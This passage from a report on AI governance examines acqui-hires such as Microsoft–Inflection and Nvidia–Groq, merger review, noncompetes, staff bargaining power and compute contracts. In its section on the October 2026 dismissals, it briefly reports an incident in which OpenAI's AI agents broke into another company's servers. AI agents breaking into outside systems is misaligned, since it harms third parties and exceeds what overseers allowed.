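Microsoft began by offering jobs to Inflection's staff individually. Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, became head of Microsoft AI, and his co-founder Karén Simonyan became its chief scientist. Microsoft told the regulator that each employee had chosen to resign, and that no offer depended on how many colleagues accepted. A start-up's board cannot veto such resignations. The board must also watch for conflicts of interest, because founders may be negotiating the start-up's terms with a company that is offering them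 jobs. The business judgment rule does not cover such conflicts, so independent directors should approve the deal.

A start-up's charter does not bind the company that hires its staff. Inflection was a public benefit corporation, but Microsoft is an ordinary one, and its directors had no duty to pursue Inflection's public purpose. Some safety promises still covered the team's work because both companies had made the same voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, including a promise to test models before release. A buyer that had not made those commitments would not have taken on Inflection's.

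Microsoft also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the date of the agreement. It said that its new employees needed the licence to use their know-how without risking a lawsuit. Inflection still owned the technology and could license it to others. A start-up's board could make its safety rules a condition of such a licence, but the rules would matter less as the team built new models. The CMA noted that AI technology can quickly become obsolete unless a skilled team keeps developing it.

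Whether the licence is exclusive also affects who has to approve the deal. Under American company law, shareholders generally vote on a merger or a sale of substantially all the company's assets. Many start-ups' charters give investors extra rights in a sale, and often count an exclusive licence of most of the technology as a sale. A non-exclusive licence usually avoids both the vote and the extra rights, so the board can often approve it alone. Special rights that protect a company's mission may not cover such a licence either. For example, the OpenAI Foundation must approve any sale of OpenAI Group's material assets, but whether that includes a non-exclusive licence would depend on the exact wording.

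The start-up can pass the licence fee on to its investors, as a dividend or by buying back their shares. *Reverse Acqui-Hires and the Quiet Consolidation of Big Tech* (Shannon, 2026) quotes legal scholars who described the fee in a later deal as "really a means to pay off its VCs" (venture capitalists).

Investors accept these deals because the team might leave anyway. Suppose a start-up is worth $1 billion with its team and $200 million without it, and a large company offers $650 million for a licence and hires the team. If the board agrees, investors have $850 million in cash and shares. If it refuses, they have $1 billion if the team stays but $200 million if it leaves. Agreeing is better for them if the chance of the team leaving anyway is above about 19 per cent. But the fee serves the start-up's public purpose only if the board keeps some of the money and spends it on that purpose.

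In return for another payment, Inflection and its shareholders waived any claims against Microsoft over the hiring. Without a waiver, a start-up might sue the new employer for using its trade secrets or for encouraging staff to break their contracts. A waiver can also protect the departing staff, who may still owe the start-up a duty of confidentiality. The board has its best chance to bargain before it signs the waiver, because the large company can hire people without the board's consent but cannot cancel the start-up's legal claims. After signing, the board can no longer use those claims to influence what the team does next.

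Microsoft also increased Inflection's credit line, removed restrictions on how the start-up could spend the money, and lent back some of its former engineers for a transition period. Inflection appointed a new chief executive and concentrated on selling AI to businesses. It still ran Pi, but in August 2024 it announced a limit on free use to reduce the strain on its computing resources. Inflection was still responsible for keeping its promises to Pi's users, but had far fewer experienced staff.

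### Six deals compared

US senators described six of these deals in a February 2026 letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The table combines their account with other reports.

| Deal | Price | People who moved | Rights obtained | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Inflection, March 2024 | About $650 million | Two co-founders and most of the staff | Non-exclusive licence, waiver of claims | A company selling AI to businesses, under a new chief executive |
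| Amazon–Adept, June 2024 | Not disclosed | Co-founders | Technology licence | A company without those founders |
| Google–Character.AI, August 2024 | Not disclosed | Co-founders | Technology licence | A company without those founders |
| Meta–Scale AI, June 2025 | More than $14 billion | Chief executive and other leading staff | 49 per cent of the company | A company that lost major customers and cut jobs |
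| Google–Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Chief executive, another co-founder and research staff | Non-exclusive licence | A business that Cognition AI bought the same month |
| Nvidia–Groq, December 2025 | $17 billion or about $20 billion | Founder, president and about 80 per cent of engineers | Non-exclusive licence to chip technology | An independent cloud company under new leaders |

The lower figure for Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, comes from Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). The senators and most other reports put the price at about $20 billion. Either way, Nvidia paid more than twice Groq's previous valuation of $7 billion. That valuation comes from 许's article *规避反垄断审查？* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

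Outcomes for the remaining companies varied widely. Groq raised $650 million after the deal and then another $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*. That is half its earlier valuation, but investors were still willing to back what remained.

Scale AI, which prepares training data for developers, fared much worse. Within weeks it cut 200 employees and ended its work with 500 contractors. Many customers, including Google, the largest, left because they considered Scale effectively part of Meta. The damage therefore came partly from Meta's shareholding, and would probably have happened even if Scale's chief executive had stayed.

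Nvidia's deal with Poolside, a start-up that develops AI models for programming, leaves more of the company in place. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to offer jobs to 109 of Poolside's staff and to pay $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to its software for building models. Poolside's three founders are staying, and Nvidia is investing another $1 billion in the company. Poolside told its investors that the deal is "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire", and it plans to distribute the $6 billion to them by the end of 2027.

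The licence fee alone comes to about $55 million per job offer, so Nvidia presumably values the software as well as the staff. Poolside also keeps its leaders, so its board has a much better chance of carrying out its decisions than Inflection's board had, although the terms of the two deals look similar.

### Why American regulators often received no notice

In American merger law, the Clayton Act prohibits a company from acquiring another's shares or assets if doing so may substantially lessen competition. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify regulators of many large acquisitions and wait before completing them. The threshold for notification has been $133.9 million since 17 February 2026, according to Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026). It was slightly lower when the six companies made their deals, and the four known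 prices were each several times higher.

The deals escaped notification because of how they were structured. Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the duty to notify covers acquisitions of voting shares, assets and interests in unincorporated businesses. A start-up doesn't own its employees, so it cannot sell them as assets. A non-exclusive licence is less like a sale than an exclusive one, because the owner can still license the technology to others. Meta bought shares in Scale AI, but they were non-voting, and companies do not normally have to notify purchases of such shares.

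It is an open question whether a licence and a set of job offers can together amount to an acquisition of assets. Regulators also have an anti-evasion rule, which the senators cited in their letter. It requires them to judge a deal by its substance if the companies structured it to avoid notification. But regulators would need evidence of that purpose, and companies often have other reasons for preferring a licence. Microsoft, for instance, said it had no use for a second chatbot or for Pi's users and brand.

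A deal can be illegal even if companies don't have to report it to regulators, as Mark Meador, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). The FTC and the Justice Department both enforce merger law and can investigate after a deal has closed, but by then the staff may have worked for their new employer for months. A judge could cancel a licence but could not order engineers to return to their old jobs. The maximum fine for failing to report a deal when required is a little over $50,000 a day, or roughly $20 million a year, which would hardly matter in a deal worth $17 billion.

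### How European authorities treated Inflection

Under British law, a deal can count as a merger if a company gains control of an "enterprise", meaning at least part of another business's activities. Microsoft argued that it had only hired workers and licensed technology, as any growing company might. The CMA considered whether Microsoft had gained more than it could have by recruiting people and buying assets separately. Nearly the whole Inflection team had brought its shared know-how, projects and ways of working to Microsoft, and carried on developing AI for consumers. The CMA concluded that hiring such a team could count as a merger even without the licence.

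The CMA nevertheless cleared the deal in September 2024. Pi had few users and had struggled to gain more, and competitors could easily copy its distinctive features, such as its focus on emotional intelligence. Losing Pi as an independent competitor was therefore unlikely to reduce competition much.

Ronan Scanlan, a lawyer quoted by Steptoe, warned that many companies might now have to check whether ordinary hiring counts as a merger. The concern is fair for borderline cases, but the CMA based its decision on the transfer of almost an entire team, which is very different from recruiting three engineers from a competitor.

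Germany's competition authority also considered the deal a de facto takeover. The price was above the €400 million at which Germany can review purchases of companies with low sales, but Pi had too few German users for the rule to apply, so the authority closed the case in November 2024 (Bundeskartellamt, *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany*, 2024). Wolters Kluwer's *Microsoft/Inflection* points out that until recently the authority hadn't thought it could review such hiring.

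The European Commission (2024) took a similar view of the deal, because Microsoft had obtained everything it needed to take over Inflection's market position. The deal was too small for automatic EU review, so seven member states asked the Commission to examine it. On 3 September 2024, the EU's highest court ruled in another case that member states cannot refer a merger to the Commission if they lack the power to review it themselves. All seven then withdrew their requests, and the Commission closed the procedure without a decision.

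All three authorities therefore treated the deal as a merger, and none of them blocked it. The Dutch regulator, ACM, was one of the regulators that had asked for a review, and it wants the power to call in small deals that worry it. It argued in *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft* that start-ups can be very valuable long before they have large sales. Italy, Denmark, Ireland, Sweden and several other countries already have such powers, according to Norton Rose Fulbright.

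A court case will determine how useful these powers are at EU level. Italy used its power to refer Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli software start-up, to the Commission. Nvidia told EU judges in March 2026 that accepting the referral was an "unlawful attempt" to expand the Commission's powers (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia-Run:ai referral an ‘unlawful attempt’ to expand EU's merger powers, judges told*). If Nvidia wins, a deal like Inflection's could again escape the Commission, although individual countries could still review it.

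The Commission also published draft merger guidelines in April 2026. They would generally protect purchases of innovative start-ups from objections, but not if the buyer is the largest company in the market or a platform covered by the EU's rules for digital gatekeepers. According to Goodwin, the draft also covers harm to workers for the first time, such as lower wages when fewer employers compete to hire them.

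### American investigations

The FTC opened an investigation into Microsoft and Inflection in 2024 and an informal inquiry into Amazon and Adept. The Justice Department was investigating Google's deal with Character.AI by May 2025. Goodwin reported that neither agency had taken enforcement action against an acqui-hire by mid-2026.

On 16 January 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency was beginning to examine whether companies used these deals to avoid merger review, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* reported that he thought the answer would differ from deal to deal, and that the FTC might publish guidance but would not necessarily need a formal rule. He also partly blamed the previous administration, saying its hostility to mergers had encouraged companies to look for alternatives.

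The senators wrote to the FTC and the Justice Department on 4 February. They called the recent deals "de facto mergers" and asked the agencies to block or reverse any that broke the law. The letter put political pressure on officials but did not oblige them to act. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who was one of the recipients, announced her departure eight days later. Her acting successor has since called acqui-hires a "red flag".

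By then, the Justice Department was already investigating Nvidia and Groq. It had started soon after the companies announced their deal in December 2025. The investigation became public in September 2026, when the *New York Times* reported that officials had sent Nvidia a formal request for information. The officials had reportedly reached no conclusion and might find that Nvidia did nothing wrong. Reuters reported that the department could fine Nvidia but was unlikely to try to reverse the deal.

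Officials may find it hard to prove that the deal was a merger. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, points out that the test in competition law is mostly who controls a company, and Nvidia did not gain control of Groq by taking a non-exclusive licence. Nvidia can also point out that Groq still exists and can license its technology to others. The British approach would suit the facts better, because it is based on what the team did before and after the move. About 80 per cent of Groq's engineers reportedly joined Nvidia, so officials could argue that the team has continued its old work there.

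### Do acqui-hires help founders and workers?

Many start-ups cannot afford to keep training new models, and an acqui-hire lets founders stop before the money runs out. Investors recover some or all of their money and can put it into other start-ups. The CMA heard that the Inflection team could continue its work on consumer AI with Microsoft's resources, while the remaining company pursued business customers. These benefits are a strong argument for an acqui-hire when the start-up would otherwise have failed.

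Speed is a weaker argument for acqui-hires, because companies that notify American regulators of a deal usually have to wait only 30 days. An in-depth investigation can take about a year, and a start-up may lose staff and customers during that time. But regulators reserve these investigations for deals that might harm competition, so acqui-hires save the most time on the deals that most need a review.

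Workers also have a good claim to change jobs freely. Stopping an engineer from moving while regulators examined a deal would work much like a temporary noncompete, a contract term that bars someone from working for a rival. Regulators could reduce this problem by reviewing the licence and the payments while leaving individuals free to resign, but a team might then leave before the review ended.

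Employees who receive an offer gain the most. Colleagues who stay may own shares in a company that has lost much of its value, and Shannon warns that this could make it harder for start-ups to recruit. A board can help by sharing the licence fee with all employees who hold shares, or by setting aside money for those who later lose their jobs. Workers could also lose if acqui-hires leave fewer employers competing for them. Meador has raised the concern that companies might hire talented people mainly to keep them from competitors.

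Acqui-hires can also put technology to use quickly. In August 2026, eight months after the Groq deal, Nvidia announced full production of the Groq 3 LPX system, according to a headline carried with 许's article. Groq would probably have struggled to match Nvidia's manufacturing and sales on its own. But an ordinary licence might have achieved much of this without the founder, the president and most of the engineers leaving. Hiring the engineers presumably sped up development, but it also weakened a potential competitor.

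### A cleared deal can still end safety commitments

Merger law protects competition, which can have little to do with whether a start-up's safety commitments survive. The CMA cleared the Inflection deal largely because Pi was a weak competitor. Suppose a start-up has 1 per cent of the market but the strictest rules on releasing dangerous models. A large company could hire its whole team with little effect on competition, and regulators would have no reason to object. The team could then work on the same technology under looser rules.

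A regulator could treat safety as part of a product's quality, as some already do with privacy. The CMA listed safety among the ways to assess AI models. If customers chose the start-up because its models were safer, its disappearance might leave them with worse products. This argument works best for harms that customers notice and care about, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice. It works less well for the risk that someone uses a model to attack a power grid, because most potential victims are not the start-up's customers, so they don't affect its market share.

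Even a successful merger case might not help. Officials could fine the buyer or make it license the technology to competitors, and giving more companies access to a dangerous model could increase the risk. A start-up's board that wants its safety rules to keep applying should therefore negotiate them into the licence before it signs the waiver, and make sure they also cover the models its former staff build next.

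## What law and pay do to keep staff from leaving

Most people who leave an AI developer resign without any deal between their old employer and the new one. The old employer can try to keep them with contract terms, lawsuits or shares they would lose by leaving. But courts almost never order anyone to keep working, so legal restraints mostly control where people may work next. If a whole team resigned, the board would lose the team's work even if every restraint were enforced. The restraints help the board before anyone resigns, by giving staff less reason to leave and rivals less reason to hire them.

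### How each restraint works

A noncompete is the strongest restraint on a whole team, because people who have all signed one cannot start work together at a rival until it expires. But the employer has to enforce it, and the law firm Macfarlanes says British employers commonly have to seek a court order, which is expensive and quickly loses its value if the court is slow. A large company that wants to hire the team can also pay the team's legal costs.

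Garden leave is a paid notice period in which a departing employee may not work for anyone else. The person is still employed during this period, so they still owe the company loyalty. Putting 50 researchers, each paid £1 million a year, on leave for six months would cost a developer £25 million, which a company that spends billions on compute can easily afford. But the researchers would do no work during that time, while their colleagues tried to cover for them.

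A non-solicitation term is meant to prevent team moves by stopping people who leave from recruiting their former colleagues, but it cannot stop those colleagues from applying for jobs on their own. It would not have helped much against Microsoft's 2023 offer to OpenAI's staff, because they already knew about it. English courts can do more if staff plan a joint departure while still employed. In *QBE v Dymoke* (2012), the High Court granted a "springboard" injunction, which takes away an unfair head start, against insurance staff who had secretly organised a competing business.

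Trade-secret law protects a company's files and methods even without a special contract. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a judge can order someone to return files or stay off a particular project, but cannot block a new job merely because of what the person knows. Courts applying some states' laws go further. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court applying Illinois law kept a manager from working at a rival for several months because it concluded that he would inevitably use PepsiCo's plans. California's courts reject that reasoning. Trade-secret law can therefore keep a team from taking code or weights, but it does much less to keep people from using know-how they remember.

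Employees who leave a company lose their unvested shares, which gives them a reason to stay. If a researcher receives $20 million in shares that vest evenly over four years, she gives up $15 million by leaving after one year. A rival can make up the loss with $15 million of its own shares. Doing so for a team of 50 on the same terms would take $750 million, which the largest technology companies could afford but a start-up rarely could. Vesting therefore protects a developer better against small competitors than against large ones. Competition for staff has also weakened vesting. In December 2025 OpenAI dropped a rule that new employees had to stay six months before any shares vested.

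### Where noncompetes are enforceable

California has refused to enforce most noncompetes since 1872. The California Code's *Business and Professions Code Section 16600* (2024) now voids any contract to the extent that it restrains someone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. One exception lets the buyer of a business hold the seller, such as a founder, to a noncompete, but a large company that only licenses a start-up's technology and hires its staff may not be able to use it.

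Since January 2024, section 16600.5 has applied California's ban on noncompetes "regardless of where and when the contract was signed". An employer that tries to enforce a void contract breaks the law, and the employee can sue. A researcher who signed a noncompete in Texas could therefore move to San Francisco and challenge the contract there, though a Texas court might still side with her old employer. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that reviewed the statute's first year, found that no California appeals court had yet ruled on how far the statute reaches.

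Employers can try to hold Californian staff with contracts that apply another state's law or send disputes to its courts. A California statute generally stops employers from requiring such terms, but Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a law firm's guide, describes an exception for employees whose own lawyers helped negotiate the contract. Senior AI researchers often have such lawyers. Section 16600.5 was probably meant to stop employers from using this exception, at least for noncompetes.

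The second way is a fixed-term contract. The guide by Seyfarth describes a case in which a California court upheld an order against Netflix, which had solicited and recruited executives on such contracts from the film studio Fox. A developer could put its whole research team on two-year contracts and sue a rival that persuaded researchers to break them. But most AI researchers can resign at any time, and many would want more money to give that up.

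Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) notes that most other states enforce noncompetes that are reasonable in length and area. The table adds comparisons from the British Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) and Florida's CHOICE Act of 2025.

| Place | Can an employer hold a highly paid AI researcher to a noncompete? |
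|---|---|
| California, North Dakota, Oklahoma | No, with narrow exceptions |
| Washington State | Yes, because its ban covers only employees who earn less than about $123,000 |
| Florida | Yes, for up to four years if the contract meets certain conditions |
| Most other US states | Yes, if the terms are reasonable |
| United Kingdom | Only if the employer can show that the terms are reasonable |
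| France, Germany, Italy | Yes, if the employer pays compensation for the period |

Bans below a salary threshold protect hairdressers and shop workers, but leave out almost everyone who knows how to train an advanced model.

In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule that would have replaced these differences with a national ban on nearly all noncompetes between employers and workers, but a federal court in Texas set it aside that August, before it took effect. On 5 September 2025 the commission, by then under Republican control, voted 3–1 to drop its appeal, according to Michigan Public's *Under Trump, the Federal Trade Commission is abandoning its ban on noncompetes* (2025). The majority objected that the rule would have displaced hundreds of state laws. The commission now challenges individual employers. Its first warning letters after the vote went to healthcare employers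 and staffing companies, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard.

### Britain's proposed reform

Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI developer, reportedly uses noncompetes of six to 12 months to keep some researchers from joining rivals, and pays them during that time (Fortune, 2025). The payments make these noncompetes much like garden leave. A judge could still refuse to enforce one that lasts longer than the company needs to protect its secrets, but few researchers would want to spend months contesting it.

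About 5 million employees in Great Britain have a noncompete, typically lasting around six months, according to the Department for Business and Trade. The department's working paper asked for views on capping the length of noncompetes, banning them completely, banning them below a salary threshold, or banning them below a threshold and capping their length above it. The Competition and Markets Authority supported the last option, according to Taylor Wessing's *Competition and Markets Authority publishes response on reform options for non-compete clauses* (2026). Under that option, DeepMind could still use noncompetes for its researchers, but they would have to be shorter if the cap were below its present terms.

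In September 2026, 22 founders and executives, including the heads of the AI companies ElevenLabs and Synthesia, asked the government for broader limits that would also cover long notice periods and garden leave. Their open letter called labour mobility "a classic collective action problem", because companies are reluctant to drop their restraints while competitors keep theirs (Koopman, 2026, *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth*). The signatories would gain from easier recruitment, but the general ban they asked for would also remove their own restraints.

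On 9 October, the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation to restrict non-compete clauses. He gave no detail about how it would work (McCafferty 2026, *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*), and Law360 reported that the Budget later that month offered little more clarity. Financial firms oppose the plan. Some leading hedge funds keep departing portfolio managers out of the market for 18 months to two years, and their representatives argue that non-competes protect intellectual property, client relationships and the money firms spend on developing staff (Hedgeweek, *Hedge funds and banks oppose UK plan to restrict non-compete clauses*).

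A ban on noncompetes might by itself change little at DeepMind. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, expects firms to use more garden leave instead, and so does the government in its paper. Workers would be better off because they would be paid, but a rival would have to wait just as long to hire them.

### What studies of noncompetes found

The legal scholar Ronald Gilson made the best-known case for California's ban on noncompete agreements in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999). He compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology cluster near Boston. Both had leading universities and a lot of early military funding, but Silicon Valley pulled ahead. Other writers had credited its open culture, and Gilson argued that the law had made this culture possible because Californian employers could not stop engineers from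 taking their experience to new companies. Each employer wanted to keep its own staff, but all of them gained from being able to hire other companies' engineers.

Gilson's argument is plausible, but he compared only two regions, which differed in many other ways. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer tested part of it in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), using monthly surveys of American workers. College-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than their counterparts in other computer clusters. Those in computer clusters elsewhere in California also moved more often, which suggests that state law plays a part. They found no such difference outside the computer industry, so the ban cannot be the whole explanation.

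In 1985 Michigan's legislature repealed a ban on noncompetes, apparently by accident, while rewriting its antitrust law. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming's *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009) used patent records to compare inventors who had patented in Michigan before the change with inventors in states that still did not enforce noncompetes. Moves between employers in Michigan fell by about 8 per cent relative to the other states. The effect was larger for inventors in narrow technical fields, who had fewer places to use their skills outside the industry. Because the repeal seems to have been accidental, it is unlikely to have been a response to economic trends that also affected moves. However, patent records show a move only when someone patents at both companies, and many AI researchers rarely patent.

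Hawaii made the opposite change in 2015, when it banned noncompetes for technology workers. In *Locked In?* (2022), Balasubramanian and colleagues used employment records to estimate that moves between employers rose by 11 per cent and pay for new hires by 4 per cent. The estimated effects of the two changes, made 30 years apart, are similar in size, which suggests that noncompetes slow departures substantially but don't come close to stopping them.

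The strongest evidence for employers' case for non-compete clauses concerns training. The Department for Business and Trade summarises research in which moving from no enforcement to average enforcement was associated with 14 per cent more training in new skills. The FTC had predicted that its ban would increase patents by 20 to 34 per cent a year, but the department finds no consensus on whether bans increase innovation overall. It also cites the FTC's estimate that research spending might fall by between 0 and 8.1 per cent.

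None of these studies covered AI researchers, whose pay and bargaining power are unusual. Averages also don't show when a team leaves together. A law could reduce individual departures by 8 per cent and still do nothing to stop a rival from hiring 50 people at once.

### The recruitment contests of 2025 and 2026

Staff still move often between AI developers despite these restraints. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) uses data from the company Zeki on 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one it lost in spring 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 the ratio of hires to departures was 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic. Of the people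 who left DeepMind over the latest 12 months, 60 per cent joined one of those three companies.

DeepMind might have lost more people without its noncompetes, so its losses don't prove that they are useless. The figures are also global, and many of Google's AI staff work in California. But the losses do show that long noncompetes cannot make up for other reasons to leave. Current and former employees told Nolan about low morale, generous offers, and the attraction of shares in competitors that had not yet gone public. Tighter rules on publishing research may also have made DeepMind less appealing to scientists.

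Teams often leave in stages. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic in June 2026, and two AlphaFold colleagues soon followed him. In August, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean and three other prominent researchers left to found a start-up, Discovery Loop. A company that hires a team can lose it again in the same way. Google paid more than $2 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer and part of his team from Character.AI, but Shazeer left for OpenAI less than two years later, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

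A young AI company is even more vulnerable to losing staff. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. One of her co-founders, Andrew Tulloch, left for Meta that October. In January 2026 she announced that the company had parted ways with another, its technology chief Barret Zoph. Within about an hour, OpenAI announced that it was rehiring him, along with co-founder Luke Metz and researcher Sam Schoenholz. Thinking Machines was a Californian company, so it couldn't have used noncompetes to keep them. It had reportedly raised $2 billion the previous summer, and its founders presumably had a lot of unvested stock, but OpenAI could afford to compete with that.

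### Trade-secret suits between developers

A developer in California can't rely on noncompetes, so it may turn to trade-secret law when staff leave. Elon Musk's xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025, accusing him of copying confidential files before he took a job at OpenAI. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there while xAI tried to recover its information. Such an order can have much the same effect as a short noncompete for one person accused of taking particular files.

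The next month xAI sued OpenAI itself, accusing it of a campaign to obtain secrets by hiring xAI's staff. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on 15 June 2026. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). xAI had already rewritten its complaint once and cannot do so again, according to Law360, but it can appeal.

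The ruling lets companies hire several people from a rival, provided they do not knowingly obtain or use its secrets. This is sensible for workers, since otherwise every large developer could threaten to sue anyone who hired its staff. But it also makes a lawsuit a poor defence against a mass departure, because a careful rival can tell its recruits to bring no files and still benefit from what they know about which ideas failed.

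### Restraints that trap or silence dissenters

A year-long noncompete might have helped OpenAI's board when staff threatened to leave in 2023, but it would also have delayed the OpenAI employees who left and founded Anthropic in 2021, several of whom were worried about safety. It would have delayed Jan Leike too, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems until May 2024. He accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic within weeks to continue his research.

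It is hard to write a contract that distinguishes these people from colleagues who leave for more money, but a contract could apply only to group departures. For example, a developer might require three months' paid leave if more than a tenth of its researchers left for the same employer within a month. Under that rule, Leike could have moved freely on his own, and a board would have had time to negotiate with a larger group. But Anthropic's founders also left as a group, so a similar rule might have applied to them. California would probably not enforce such a rule.

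Short paid leave seems the best compromise where the law allows it. Three months would give a board time to explain a decision or find replacements, and staff with serious objections could still leave without needing savings. A year would be much harder to justify, because AI methods change so quickly that a researcher's knowledge could be out of date before she was allowed to use it.

Employers can also restrict what people say after they leave. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, refused to sign even though he believed this would cost him about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said that he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken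 back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents with such terms, signed by Altman and other executives. OpenAI removed the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

Such agreements do little to stop a team from leaving, and may lead unhappy employees to leave sooner if they expect the terms to get worse. They mainly keep directors and the public from learning why people left. OpenAI's directors had trouble in 2023 partly because they knew so little about their staff, and silence from former employees would make that problem worse.

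### The dismissals of October 2026

Dissenters who want to stay can also lose their jobs. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later they published a letter to the company's safety bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a model's release (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026)).

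OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not publish the details. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), Korbak replied that the company had blamed the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought in METR, a nonprofit, to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's servers.

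The letter described Balesni's work with other companies on keeping advanced AI systems open to monitoring, and said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also feared that communications about their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the messages sent to METR. A developer has good reason to limit what its employees share, since a careless message could expose a security weakness or a customer's data. But an evaluator cannot do its work if staff fear they will lose their jobs for answering frankly. OpenAI could reduce the doubt by letting its safety committee, or an outside lawyer acceptable to both sides, examine the messages and publish a summary.

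California law would give people in this position only partial protection. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain safety staff for reporting serious dangers to a state or federal authority, or to someone inside the company who has authority over the employee or the power to investigate. The act does not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR. Even a researcher who could easily find another job might therefore hesitate to give METR information that the safety committee needs.

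### Will AI weaken the staff's bargaining power?

Staff can threaten a board only if their departure would do serious harm. As AI systems do more of a developer's research, that harm may shrink. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a company with staff, weights and compute earned 100 a year, but only 30 after its researchers left. If AI could do enough of the researchers' work to keep earnings at 80, a mass departure would cost the company 20 a year instead of 70. The board could then insist on an unpopular decision even if it expected many people to resign.

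But the researchers who remain could become harder to replace. People may still have to choose which problems to work on, judge surprising results and decide how much of the company's compute each project gets. If 20 people do this for a whole company, losing 15 of them could be as damaging as losing several hundred employees would have been in 2023. Twenty people can also agree to threaten to leave together more easily than 700 can, and without a public letter.

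AI also affects what staff can gain by leaving. A small group with rented AI systems might be able to start a competitor that would once have needed hundreds of engineers, which would make leaving more attractive. But a rival whose AI can rediscover unpublished methods has less reason to pay for someone's know-how. In both cases compute would probably become more important, so researchers may lose some bargaining power to the companies that supply it.

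Developers were still competing hard for staff in 2026. According to Zeki data reported by Nolan, research and engineering staff grew by 97 per cent a year at OpenAI and 152 per cent at Anthropic. AI had therefore probably not yet made researchers easy to replace. But this growth is weak evidence about the future, because a company may hire quickly to direct AI systems that later need fewer people to direct them.

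The best evidence on staff leverage would come from comparing developers that lost many senior staff with similar ones that did not. Researchers could measure how long each took to release its next model and how much that model improved on the last one. If departures in 2027 caused much shorter delays than departures of the same size in 2024, staff would probably have lost leverage. Researchers would have to account for people who leave because a project is already failing.

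Pay would help to show which staff had lost bargaining power. If salaries fell for most researchers but rose for a few who direct AI systems, that power would have become more concentrated. A fall in developers' use of garden leave would also suggest that staff had lost power, since a company has little reason to pay a departing employee to stay at home for six months if a rival could learn the same things from its own AI.

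If staff had less bargaining power, it would be easier for a board to stop a dangerous project, but also to continue one. In 2023 OpenAI's directors had to take seriously a letter in which 747 employees threatened to quit. If AI could keep the research going without the staff, a board could ignore such a letter even if the staff were right.

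## Compute contracts and the cost of changing supplier

If AI takes over more of the researchers' work, a developer will depend less on its staff and more on the companies that supply its compute. Leading developers rent most of their compute under contracts that often run for many years. The terms determine how quickly either side can leave. They also affect how much a developer would lose if its board halted a model, because the developer may still have to pay for the unused chips.

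### What the contracts contain

An exclusivity clause requires a developer to buy compute from only one supplier, or to sell its models through only one cloud. A right of first refusal is weaker. The developer can look for other suppliers, but it must give its existing supplier the chance to match any offer before accepting it. Competitors may not bother to prepare an offer if they expect the existing supplier to match it.

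Reserved capacity is compute that the supplier must keep available for one customer. The supplier usually wants a minimum payment in return. If a developer promises to spend $10 billion a year and uses only $6 billion of compute, it still owes the other $4 billion, which lawyers call a true-up.

Some contracts let either side end them for any reason by giving notice. Others run for the full term unless one side seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. Suppliers borrow heavily to build data centres, so they and their lenders prefer contracts that customers cannot easily end.

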